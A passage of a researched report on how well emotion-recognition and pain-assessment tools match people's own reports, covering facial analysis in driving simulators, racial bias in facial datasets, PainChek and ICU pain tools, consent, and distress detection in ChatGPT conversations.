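The monologues studied by El-Tawil and colleagues are better evidence of a gap between felt and displayed emotion, because observers and speakers rated the same recordings. The researchers also tested two possible ways to close the gap. One was to use a large language model without training it on observers' labels. Its agreement with speakers' own ratings was 0.336 for valence and 0.039 for arousal, about the same as that of smaller text models trained on observers' labels. A second large language model gave no valid answer for at least 15 monologues.

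El-Tawil and colleagues also trained models on self-reports from 2,411 segments of acted conversation. The extra training made little difference to one text model, whose valence score on the monologues rose from 0.317 to 0.342, but the speech model's valence score fell from 0.258 to 0.040. The researchers think it probably fell because the training speech was acted. If so, developers cannot assume that self-reports from one setting will make a system accurate in another.

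Neither study shows how well a model would do if it combined face, voice and words. Dragut and colleagues scored faces and words separately, and El-Tawil and colleagues did the same with sound and transcripts. Google and OpenAI have released newer models than the ones tested, which may well do better.

### Feeling unsafe with a neutral face

A frightening ride might be a better test than a conversation, which may encourage people to control their faces. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 32 people sat in a simulator on a moving platform while an automated car took a bend and stopped at a sign. The car drove either calmly or more aggressively, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Participants continuously rated their comfort by turning a knob from 0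 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

Comfort fell most when the car drove aggressively and the pedestrian crossed. The researchers analysed faces in this condition because it was the most likely to produce a visible reaction. Of the 24 people analysed, 15 had neutral expressions throughout both runs. Of the other nine, eight looked happy, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant label. A company relying on the camera would have concluded that its passengers felt neutral or happy.

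The researchers compared the videos with the comfort ratings and found no visible reaction that the software had missed. This suggests that most participants kept a neutral face, though software that measured small muscle movements might have found something. Participants also knew they were in a simulator, and none used the emergency stop button, so real danger might produce more fear. Van Elburg and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which software labelled 94.3 per cent of images neutral and none fearful.

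Skin conductance and the car's movements predicted discomfort better. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the comfort ratings and tested it on each of 14 participants, leaving that person's data out of the training. Its predictions from skin conductance alone correlated positively with all 14 people's ratings, and 11 of the correlations were statistically significant. With the car's acceleration alone, all 14 correlations were significant and much stronger. Adding skin conductance to acceleration barely changed the correlations.

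The simulator probably exaggerates how useful acceleration is, because the car moved the same way every time it used a given driving style, so the network could learn what people usually felt at each point of the route. Still, a company trying to find out which manoeuvres upset passengers may learn more from the car's acceleration than from their faces. Similarly, a railway knows which trains it has cancelled and can expect frustration on those platforms without analysing anyone's face. It would not know which passengers needed help, but the driving experiment gives no reason to think that facial analysis would identify them.

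### Whose faces the software misreads

The network in the driving study had performed well on photographs from the internet. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, suggest one reason why such results may not carry over to real encounters. They examined 381 images from AffectNet, described earlier, and 380 from RAF-DB, a similar collection. Researchers present both as containing faces "in the wild", but Khan and Stinson judged 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB sample to be posed.

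Khan and Stinson used rough signs to judge whether an image was posed: a smile without raised cheeks, a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, or a well-lit person looking straight at the camera. They sampled equal numbers of images for each emotion, so their percentages do not apply to the full collections, which contain far more happy faces. Even if the true shares of posed images are somewhat lower, a test on these collections will include many expressions that people made for a camera.

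Khan and Stinson then ran two models, one trained on each collection, on photographs of people whom observers had sorted by race. They counted how many of the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were actually smiling or neutral. The table gives their percentages, with the sums in the last column.

| Race as judged by observers | Smiling, % of negative labels | Neutral, % of negative labels | Smiling or neutral, % |
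|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4 | 32.7 | 56.1 |
| Latino | 29.8 | 42.7 | 72.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| East Asian | 35.6 | 47.8 | 83.4 |
| Black | 33.0 | 51.2 | 84.2 |
| Indian | 35.2 | 53.9 | 89.1 |

If staff approached everyone these models gave a negative label, 84 per cent of the Black people approached would be smiling or have a neutral expression, compared with 56 per cent of the white people. For neutral expressions, every other group differed statistically significantly from white faces, including Middle Eastern faces, which the table omits. For smiles, the difference was not significant for Latino or Middle Eastern faces.

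The percentages would be different in a real crowd, because they depend on how often each group smiles in the photographs, and the researchers tried to draw equal numbers of faces for each predicted emotion. They also don't show how often the models give a smiling Black person a negative label, because they are calculated from the faces labeled negative, not from all the smiling faces. Nobody asked the people photographed what they felt, so the audit measures only errors about displayed emotion. Someone with a neutral face may be sad, but nothing visible in the photographs justified labeling neutral faces as sad more often for some races than for others.

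Only 4 per cent of the images that Khan and Stinson sampled from the training collections showed people with the darkest skin. They suspect that this contributed to the errors, although they could not test it. Van Elburg and colleagues excluded participants whose expressions their software could not read reliably, and they mention glasses, a downward gaze and skin tone as causes. An accuracy figure for the remaining participants does not count these failures.

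The best evidence that culture affects the readings is still the failure of Cowen and colleagues' American model on Japanese participants. The evidence on age is weaker. Dragut and colleagues included people in their twenties and people over 80 but did not compare errors by age, and 20 participants would have been too few to do so reliably. Two robot studies with older adults had no younger group, so they cannot show whether age made the readings worse, but they reveal some practical problems.

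In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a robot accompanied 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path in a hospital. The researchers set up two cameras to record the participants' expressions, but abandoned the facial data because the software often mislabelled it. They blamed uneven lighting, the distance to the cameras and the participants' habit of looking down as they walked. Other software did not solve the problem. The same conditions will often occur when people walk through a station.

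Leven and colleagues relied instead on questionnaires, body signals and the distance people kept from the robot. These measures sometimes gave conflicting results. Participants had larger skin-conductance responses when they rested a forearm on the robot's arm than when they walked beside it without contact, which the researchers interpret as slightly more stress. However, the responses during contact differed significantly only from those during sitting, not from those during ordinary walking. Every participant gave the contact the lowest possible score for tension, and it received the best overall rating, 8.9 out of 10. Participants may have been polite to the interviewer, or the contact may have aroused them without making them tense. Skin conductance had tracked discomfort in the simulator, but in this study it would have been a poor substitute for asking participants how they felt.

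In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), 35 people aged 70 or over talked to a small robot and to a human stranger, in varying order, while software assigned one of seven emotions to their faces. The software classified one participant as happy 98 per cent of the time with the robot and roughly 70 per cent with the human. This person met the human first and may have relaxed by the second conversation. Across the whole group there was little difference, with 14 people classified as happy for more than half of the conversation with the robot and 13 for more than half of the one with the human.

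The researchers conclude from the smiles that participants accepted the robot as a conversation partner. They did not compare the facial readings with what participants said they felt, and people may smile at a 72-centimetre robot out of politeness or amusement. In the questionnaire, most participants called the robot friendly, but some did not find it calming, and few wanted its attention.

When Yamamoto and colleagues reviewed the videos, they found that the labels "sad" and "disgust" often appeared while people were working out a question or thinking of an answer, so they interpret these labels as signs of concentration. This is plausible and fits the poker faces in the study by Dragut and colleagues. But Yamamoto and colleagues accepted the software's positive readings and explained away many of its negative ones, without self-reports to justify either decision. A care home that did the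 same could dismiss real sadness as concentration.

None of these robot studies measures errors for people with cognitive disabilities. Dragut and colleagues excluded anyone with a known cognitive impairment, and both studies of older adults required participants to pass a cognitive screening test. These exclusions were reasonable because the research depended on informed consent and questionnaires, but they left out some of the people for whom care providers most want emotion recognition. A system would also need separate testing on people whose condition limits facial movement, since their faces may show little of what they feel.

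### Rating an emotion as it happens

With the comfort knob in the driving study, participants did not have to remember how they had felt at a particular bend, as they would in an interview. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2026) describes SAMotion, a phone and tablet app built for the same purpose. A passenger in an automated vehicle taps one of three emojis for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they feel). The app sends each rating to the vehicle, so researchers can match it to what the vehicle was doing at the time.

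The SAMotion app uses a simpler version of the Self-Assessment Manikin, an established scale with five drawings for each dimension. To test it, the researchers showed film clips to 11 people, six of whom used the original scale and five the app. The two groups' ratings of the clips correlated at 0.88 for valence, 0.71 for arousal and 0.90 for dominance. This suggests that people using the app rank clips in much the same order as people using the original scale, but the sample was tiny. Participants rated each clip after it finished, so the test did not show how well people can rate themselves during a ride.

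Using the app distracts passengers from the experience. It can also make them look down and move their heads. Schneider and colleagues left it out of one car study because head movements would have disturbed the brain-activity readings. In another study, they found that a camera on the handheld tablet was too low to analyse passengers' faces, so combining self-ratings with facial analysis required a second, mounted camera.

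In the final study, 32 passengers rode through city traffic, and their ratings clustered shortly after the places where their breathing was fastest. The researchers interpret this as a delay in self-assessment. Some delay may be useful if, as Dudzik and Broekens argue, people can be asked too soon. Breathing also doesn't reliably show the exact moment of an emotion, since it changes when a passenger talks to the safety operator.

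Missing ratings are a bigger problem. Almost all the events that passengers in the final study recorded were negative or neutral. They may have had few pleasant moments, or they may have tapped only when something seemed worth reporting. Researchers therefore cannot assume that passengers felt nothing when they gave no rating.

Ratings given continuously with a knob have the same weakness. Van Elburg and colleagues excluded the ratings of two people who turned the knob only at the end of the ride or not at all. They also excluded a participant whose scores they considered unrealistic and who thought it normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian. That person may have been comfortable, so the exclusion shows that researchers can overrule a self-report simply because it is unusual.

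Schneider and colleagues recommend cameras, voice recordings and breathing sensors as practical tools for studying passengers. They do not report how accurately cameras or voice recordings predicted the passengers' own ratings, so the recommendation is about how easy the data are to collect.

The app is clearly better for privacy than a camera alone because a passenger knows when she is giving information about her emotions and can choose not to tap. Her ratings are still personal data, especially when the vehicle stores them with her location, and she cannot easily object to a use that nobody has explained to her. A station could collect similar feedback without identifying anyone, for example with a button on the platform. However, it would get responses only from people who chose to press the button, and someone in acute distress might well walk past.

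## Clinical studies of people who cannot describe their own state

Newborns, heavily sedated patients and many people with advanced dementia cannot report how they feel, even with a button or knob. Most clinical research on reading their faces concerns pain. The EU's AI Act classes pain as a physical state rather than an emotion, but pain is also distressing, and software detects it in much the same way as emotions.

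Some patients who cannot speak can still answer questions. In *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients* (Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues, 2026), 18 patients on ventilators, with a tube in the airway, reported their pain by nodding or pointing to a scale. Another 21 were not conscious enough to do this. Staff should therefore try a simple question before they rely on anyone's reading of a patient's face.

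### How PainChek produces a score

PainChek is a phone and tablet app that carers and clinicians use to assess pain in people with dementia. Its developers explain the scoring in *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018). The carer points the camera at the person's face for three seconds, and the software adds a point for each of nine action units it finds that earlier research had linked to pain. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 further items, and each yes adds a point: nine are about the voice, seven about movement, seven about behaviour, four about activity and six about the body. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 or more severe pain.

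PainChek is mostly a carer's checklist, and the automated part supplies at most 9 of the 42 points. If the camera finds four signs in a resident's face, and her carer ticks two items for her voice and three for her movement, she scores 9, which is classed as mild pain. If the carer overlooks the three movement items, she scores 6, which is classed as no pain. Even if the camera found all nine facial signs, she would score only in the mild range if the carer ticked nothing.

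Australia cleared the app in 2017 and Canada in 2020, both as a Class I medical device. In the United States, the FDA (2025) authorised the adult version in October 2025 as a Class II prescription device. Trained health workers may use it for nursing-home residents who are non-verbal and have moderate to severe dementia, and they must interpret the score alongside all other clinical information. In Australia, the TGA's *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd* (2025) covers a wider group, allowing the company to advertise the app for people with dementia "and other communication disorders" who cannot report their own pain.

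### How well it agrees with other pain scales

Researchers usually compare PainChek with the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer rates six kinds of sign, including facial expression and vocal sounds, from absent to severe. In early studies, PainChek's developers, Atee and colleagues, found correlations with the Abbey scale of 0.88 in a study of 40 care-home residents and 0.91 in a study of 34. They calculated a sensitivity of 96.1 per cent and a specificity of 91.4 per cent from the second study.

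The larger American study that preceded the FDA's decision had less favorable results, which PainChek reports in *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a support page for users. In five nursing homes, one rater used PainChek while another used the Abbey scale, and neither saw the other's scores. The analysis covered 103 residents. The last column of the table shows how often PainChek gave the same result when staff repeated the assessment, with a range where the figure depended on which assessment was the reference.

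| Pain level | Agreement with Abbey scale, % (95% confidence interval) | Target | Met | Agreement on repeat, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 (88.7–96.8) | Lower limit above 85 | Yes | 76–82 |
| Mild | 69.1 (62.0–76.1) | Lower limit above 73 | No | 56–66 |
| Moderate | 75.0 (65.4–86.8) | Estimate above 73 | Yes | 39–53 |
| Severe | 83.3 (66.7–100) | Estimate above 73 | Yes | 25 |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet. PainChek would have missed both if they had also required the lower limit to exceed 73 per cent. The company warns that the study included too few residents in severe pain to show how well the app recognises it. The repeat results are poor for anyone in more than mild pain, although some residents' pain may have changed between assessments. The Abbey scale was even less consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.73 for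 PainChek, where 1 is perfect consistency.

The 92.6 per cent agreement on "no pain" is in effect a specificity, so a nurse cannot tell from it how often a "no pain" result is right. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) give a predictive value of 75.5 per cent for "no pain" in the same study. If they calculated it in the usual way, the Abbey rater saw pain in about a quarter of the cases that PainChek rated "no pain". Two of the five researchers worked for PainChek.

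The app's threshold is a bigger problem in hospital. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested PainChek on 63 patients with dementia in London. It indicated pain in 14 per cent of assessments at rest. The Abbey scale indicated pain in 43 per cent of the patients, and PAINAD, another observer scale, in 40 per cent. Sampson and colleagues call PainChek valid and reliable, partly because its scores correlated with the Abbey scale at 0.76 and with PAINAD at 0.53. But a ward that switched from either scale to PainChek would find pain about a third as often, and the study cannot show whether the difference would be missed pain or fewer false alarms.

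### Newborns and intensive care

*NeoLoc-68* (2026) reports that software trained on adult faces places landmarks poorly on newborns in clinical settings, because hospital equipment often covers part of the face, head positions vary, and the image blurs when a baby in pain suddenly moves.

In *Evaluation of Pain in Infants of the First 100 Days of Age*, Acikgoz, Yigit and Celik (2026) made one-minute video and sound recordings of 1,000 babies in a Turkish neonatal unit. Three researchers rated a few seconds of each recording on N-PASS, a scale that nurses use to assess newborns' pain, and their ratings agreed closely. A model trained on the video and sound from 800 of the babies correctly predicted whether pain was present in 82 per cent of a test group of 100, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Acikgoz and colleagues do not report sensitivity or specificity, so the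 errors could be mostly missed pain or mostly false alarms. The babies were at most five days old, and none had had surgery, taken painkillers or been seriously ill, so the result may not apply to the sicker infants who most need pain relief.

A facial system for adults in intensive care detected severe pain more accurately than mild pain. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, recorded 61 patients in Beijing after surgery. A nurse and a doctor scored 251 one-minute recordings on the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT), which covers the face, body movements, muscle tension and sounds. The best model distinguished severe pain from no pain with 84.7 per cent accuracy, but mild pain from no pain with only 70.6 per cent. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used these same patients to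 choose which facial movements the model would analyse.

Cui and colleagues excluded patients who had a breathing tube, were deeply sedated, had dementia or delirium, or could not report pain. As in the robot studies, these exclusions ruled out nearly everyone for whom a nurse would need the system. The researchers also controlled the lighting and asked patients to look at the camera.

### Comparing one observer with another

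All these accuracy figures measure agreement with an observer. PainChek and the Abbey scale also cover many of the same signs, so a high correlation between them is partly due to that overlap. If a resident in pain sits still and silent, both may miss the pain, and their agreement will count as a correct result.

The Abbey scale is a weak basis for judging pain in people with dementia. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found eight studies of the scale and judged the evidence for its use limited overall, though observers agreed well with one another. An earlier review, *Pain assessment for people with dementia*, describes its conceptual basis as unclear. N-PASS is a similarly weak basis for judging pain in ventilated newborns. According to *Reliability and Validity of the Neonatal Pain, Agitation, and Sedation Scale*, researchers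 checked it against other observer scales, clinical signs or brain recordings, in samples of 30 to 90 babies.

Researchers cannot check a scale against self-reports when patients are unable to give them, but they sometimes fail to ask patients who can. Every patient in the Beijing study could communicate pain, yet the researchers trained the model on staff ratings. Sampson and colleagues write that self-report was not possible in their London group, but 24 of the 62 patients whose severity was recorded had mild or very mild dementia. Some of them could probably have answered "Does it hurt?", even if they could not give informed consent to a study.

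When patients cannot describe their pain, researchers can test a tool during a procedure that is known to hurt. Shahiri and colleagues did this with a finger sensor that combines heart rate, skin conductance, temperature and other signals into a score from 0 to 100. The median score was 26 while staff suctioned fluid from patients' mouths or airways, compared with 9 while a blood-pressure cuff inflated, so the sensor clearly responded to something about suctioning. However, 7 of the 18 patients who could answer said the suctioning did not hurt. Labelling everyone as in pain during suctioning would have been wrong for 39 per cent of that group.

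Another check is whether scores fall after pain relief. In *Parental Assessment of Postsurgical Pain in Infants at Home*, Sada, Chivers and colleagues (2024) followed 69 families after their baby sons' circumcisions. Forty-five parents used PainChek Infant, which looks for six facial movements and has no carer's checklist, and the others marked the baby's pain on a line. Scores fell in 94.5 per cent of the assessments where parents had done something to help. The most common remedies were feeding alone and feeding with medicine, which weakens this evidence, because a hungry baby who stopped grimacing after a feed would also have counted as a success.

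Even a randomised trial can fail to show whether a treatment relieves a baby's pain. Nurses often give babies a little sugar solution before a heel prick, and many trials found that it reduces signs of pain. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* describes a blinded trial in which sugar changed neither the brain's response to the prick nor the reflex that pulls the foot away. Sugar may calm a baby's face without relieving the pain, or it may make the pain less unpleasant without changing those signals. As with fear, researchers need people's own reports to interpret brain activity, and babies cannot give any.

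The most convincing check uses patients who can still report how they feel. Among the 18 conscious patients in the Montreal study by Shahiri and colleagues, the sensor's score had a correlation of 0.65 with reported pain intensity. The score did not track how distressing patients found the procedure, though some may have misunderstood the question about distress. A company could reasonably argue that a signal that tracks pain in conscious patients will also track it in similar patients who are sedated.

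In the other half of the study, the 21 patients who could not report their pain had about the same sensor scores whether or not the CPOT indicated pain. At least half of those with pain on the CPOT scored below 25, a common threshold for the device. The group was small and the CPOT may have been wrong, so this does not prove that the sensor fails, but it does mean that success with conscious patients cannot replace evidence from unconscious ones. The FDA has authorised the monitor as an aid during general anaesthesia, a different setting from intensive care (*De Novo Classification Request for PMD-200*).

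### Pain, fear and illness

PainChek's behaviour and activity items are especially easy to misinterpret. Six of them require knowledge of the previous week: withdrawn or otherwise altered behaviour, inappropriate behaviour, resisting care, prolonged rest, disturbed sleep and changed routines. A woman with dementia who is frightened by her first days on a ward could easily show all six. She would score 6 with no facial signs, and one tightened eyelid would move her score into the mild pain range. An infection or delirium could cause the same changes in behaviour and activity.

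Sampson and colleagues found that two raters agreed slightly better overall without these six items, which hospital staff often lack the knowledge to answer. Removing them barely changed the correlations with the other scales. The items are more useful in a care home, where staff know how a resident usually behaves, but even there a change in behaviour may show only that something is wrong, not what it is.

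Sampson and colleagues also compared PainChek with a scale of uncomfortable symptoms, such as shortness of breath. Patients with worse symptoms tended to have higher PainChek scores (a moderate correlation of about 0.56). This could be because pain causes some of the discomfort, or because the app counts breathlessness as pain. The researchers suggest that PainChek may be able to separate the two, because its scores differed between rest and movement. That difference is not enough, because being moved can frighten people or leave them short of breath as well as hurt them.

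PainChek Infant leaves this problem to the user. Before each scan, the app tells parents to rule out hunger, thirst, fright, heat, cold, tiredness, a dirty nappy, trapped wind and a wish for comfort. This advice is sensible, and it is needed because the face does not reveal the cause, but a parent who could reliably rule out everything on the list would already have done most of the diagnosis.

Training software on more faces will not fully stop it from confusing similar states while the observers who label those faces confuse them too. *Neonatal intensive care nurses' assessment of preterm infants' pain and sedation* notes that signs of stress in newborns often resemble signs of pain, and that confusing them leads to inadequate pain relief and unwarranted drugs.

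### Untreated pain and unnecessary drugs

*fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* reports that surgeons in the 1980s routinely operated on infants who had received drugs to stop them moving but not enough pain relief. Doctors had taken babies' reactions for reflexes. Staff using emotion recognition software could make a similar mistake if they treated a calm face as proof of comfort. *Clinical thresholds in pain-related facial activity* reports that many newborns show little or no facial reaction to a painful stimulus despite a clear response in the brain.

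Sedation makes a calm face harder to interpret. A heavily sedated patient may be in pain without grimacing, and a drug that paralyses the muscles removes facial signs altogether. If staff responded to a high facial score with more sedation, the score could fall while the pain continued, leaving a misleading record of successful treatment.

False alarms cause harm too, since painkillers and sedatives have side effects, and a patient treated for pain may really have an infection or be short of breath. PainChek's website lists reduced use of painkillers and antipsychotics among the tool's benefits. This reduction would be good if residents had been receiving drugs they did not need. But a tool that overlooked pain would also reduce painkiller use, so the benefit depends on whether residents were at least as comfortable afterwards.

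The right threshold depends on how much harm each of the two errors would do. A fairly low score is enough reason for a nurse to look for a cause, reposition someone or offer a warm blanket, because a mistake would do little harm. Giving a strong opioid or deepening sedation requires much better evidence. A low score should never be a reason to withhold pain relief after an operation that would hurt almost anyone, or to dismiss a daughter who says her mother goes quiet only when in pain.

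Better detection is also useless if nobody acts on it. *Video-Based versus On-Site Neonatal Pain Assessment in Neonatal Intensive Care Units* cites a study in which only 32.5 per cent of newborns' pain records led to any treatment, with or without drugs. Treatment may not have been needed in some of the other cases, but a unit that already leaves recorded pain untreated will not help its patients much by recording more of it.

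### Agreeing and refusing on someone's behalf

In all these studies, someone agreed to the research on behalf of patients who could not decide. Parents did so for the newborns, and a legally authorised representative signed for each resident in the American nursing homes. In London, staff first asked the patient. If the patient lacked the capacity to decide, staff asked a relative or carer, or, if they could find nobody, a senior clinician not directly involved in the patient's care. Relatives agreed for 56 of the 63 patients, clinicians agreed for six, and one patient consented personally.

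Such agreement need not be permanent. In Montreal, the researchers asked patients who regained the ability to decide whether they wanted to remain in the study. Hospitals could do the same with routine monitoring: they could tell recovered patients that software had assessed them and ask what should happen to the recordings. The researchers also asked separately about video. They had no permission to film 9 of the 39 patients, so they sent a second observer to the bedside instead. With a single form covering "monitoring", they could not have told which patients they were allowed to film.

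Relatives do not always know what the patient would have wanted, and they may be too distressed to think about it. Thirteen of the 15 refusals in Montreal came from family members, who said they felt overwhelmed and anxious. A stressed relative might also agree to anything a nurse suggests. The decision should depend on what the patient would have wanted and what is likely to help her. A care home should not count the staff time it saves as a benefit to her.

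A person who cannot give consent can still refuse, for example by turning away from the phone, covering her face or pushing the carer's hand aside. PainChek includes "resisting care" among its scored items, so her objection could add a point to her pain score. The carer should treat the behaviour both as possible evidence of pain and as a refusal of the camera, which means putting the phone away, looking for a cause and perhaps trying again later. If she keeps objecting, she should still get pain relief, and the carer can assess her pain without the camera because the app allows manual scoring of the face.

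Continuous monitoring intrudes on patients much more than a three-second scan, because a camera over the bed records visitors and intimate care, and the patient cannot leave. The case for it is that pain comes and goes between checks. Cui and colleagues cite research in which 43.3 per cent of intensive care units assessed pain relief and sedation less often than every four hours, and they propose software that would alert nurses to possible pain. But their system analysed one-minute recordings made under controlled conditions. If it scored a pain-free patient every minute with a specificity of 95 per cent, it would raise about 72 false alarms a day, and nurses might soon start ignoring them.

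The possible benefit could justify a camera for a few days after major surgery if the patient cannot report pain, staff have time to respond and the hospital deletes the footage promptly. A camera is much harder to justify for a resident who may live under it for years, especially if a carer who knows her could check on her more often. The most useful evidence would come from a trial comparing continuous monitoring with frequent checks by staff. It would need to measure comfort, drug use and false alarms, and ask every patient who recovered whether they would accept the camera again.

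## Detecting distress in chats and calls: missed cases and false alarms

Software that looks for distress in chats and calls has better evidence than a camera at a ticket barrier, but far more people to assess. Unlike a heavily sedated patient, someone typing to a chatbot can say exactly how they feel, and some people write things there that they have told nobody else. Distress here means suffering or crisis that may call for help. Most systems and tests look for something narrower, usually signs of suicidal thoughts.

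### From a message to an alert

A classifier assigns a label or a score to a message or a whole conversation. The operator sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers a response. The mildest response is to change the chatbot's next reply, which may also include a crisis line number. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had begun sending ChatGPT conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

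When a parent and a teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts, flagged exchanges go to specially trained staff, who may alert the parent (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*). The parent does not get the full transcript (ConsumerAffairs, *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*). A separate feature lets users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact, but Chatterjee (2026) warns in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person in crisis may struggle to set it up.

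These responses need different thresholds. An unnecessary helpline number is a minor irritation, while an unnecessary alert tells parents something about a private conversation.

On a phone line, the operator may also want to know whom to call back, as Budapest Bank did. Call systems that look for depression often use a questionnaire about the previous two weeks as ground truth. Software that predicted the answers well might still miss a crisis during a call, because many depressed people are not suicidal and some people in crisis are not depressed. The monologues studied by El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that the sound of a voice may also be a weak guide.

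### Classifiers and self-reports on ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared automated readings with people's own answers in two linked studies. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 classifiers, each a written question that a language model answered with yes, no or unsure. Five assessed whole conversations for loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other twenty looked for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". These ran only if a related broad classifier had returned yes, so when a broad classifier missed something, the specific cues could be missed too. Together, the classifiers measure emotional language more than distress, and a cheerful user who calls ChatGPT her best friend could activate several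 of them.

In the first study, the researchers ran the classifiers on more than three million conversations and received 4,076 survey responses. They focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of users. The classifiers worked from transcripts, so they could not detect a trembling voice.

The classifier results partly matched people's self-reports. Among about 400 people with survey answers and mostly English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues. But heavy users' conversations triggered some classifiers more than twice as often as the random sample's did, while the two groups' survey answers differed only slightly. Heavy users may not have noticed how emotional their conversations had become, or the most attached ones may have ignored the survey. The classifiers may also have been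 wrong.

The second study was a 28-day randomised trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic. Participants rated their valence and arousal after each day's session and completed longer questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

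In the 31,857 conversations, people who were lonelier at the start generally showed more emotional cues. So did those who used ChatGPT longest, who also reported more dependence. Participants assigned personal topics activated the classifiers more than those who chose their own, and reported more loneliness, but they reported less dependence and less problematic use after the researchers adjusted for time spent. A company that treated emotional language as a sign of dependence would therefore have flagged the group that, for the same time spent, reported less of it.

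The trial also showed that comparisons between ordinary users can mislead. In an earlier sample from the platform, most classifiers activated three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the classifiers for the chatbot's own messages activated more often in text. People who choose to talk to a chatbot probably differ from those who type.

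False alarms can also become more likely as conversations get longer. In the trial analysis, a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of messages at random, it would wrongly flag about 39 per cent of conversations with 50 messages. Phang and colleagues warn of this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. For the platform data, they avoided it by classifying each conversation as a whole.

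The researchers had checked each classifier only on a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics about groups, which is a reasonable use of imperfect classifiers. An operator who sent alerts based on the same flags would need to know how often a flag was right about one person, which cannot be determined from the correlations with survey answers.

Trial participants gave informed consent to the analysis of their individual data. To protect platform users, the researchers labelled conversations automatically, without anyone reading them, and kept only the labels. They linked these labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time, so the labels were not anonymous.

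### How rare a crisis is

OpenAI's most detailed figures on distress are in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07 per cent of users and 0.01 per cent of messages.

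ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 was more than a million people. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the 2025 rate, that would be at least 1.5 million people, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

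This base rate is far lower than the 2 per cent assumed for the station, so false alarms are an even bigger problem. The table assumes a million users, 1,500 of them in crisis, and a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so the system flags 1,350 of the users in crisis. The specificities are hypothetical.

| Specificity, % | People wrongly flagged | Flagged people who are in crisis, % |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99,850 | 1.3 |
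| 99 | 9,985 | 12 |
| 99.9 | about 1,000 | 57 |
| 99.99 | about 100 | 93 |

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing the problem to screening for a rare disease and accepting some false positives to find enough real cases. But the post does not give the sensitivity or specificity of OpenAI's detection.

The 0.15 per cent figure is uncertain for this reason. If it were the uncorrected share of users flagged, and the classifier had 90 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the true rate at about 0.06 per cent. OpenAI may already have corrected for such errors. The figure also covers only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who planned suicide but wrote nothing explicit about it.

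In an OpenAI test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI had selected conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and its standards covered more than referral to a helpline. The remaining 9 per cent is therefore neither the failure rate in ordinary use nor the share of crises that the system misses. ABC7 News appears to have misread this result when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 per cent of the time.

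### Tests of current models

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested whether a model could still recognise a suicidal statement late in a long conversation. They tested this separately from the quality of the model's reply. They inserted 400 clinician-validated statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, into therapy and synthetic transcripts after as many as 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then classified the statements.

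The clinicians' average F1 score was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Models in every family got worse as the conversation lengthened, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The content of the preceding turns affected performance more than length alone, and adversarial content lowered it most. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in therapy transcripts, and is an easy change for an operator to make.

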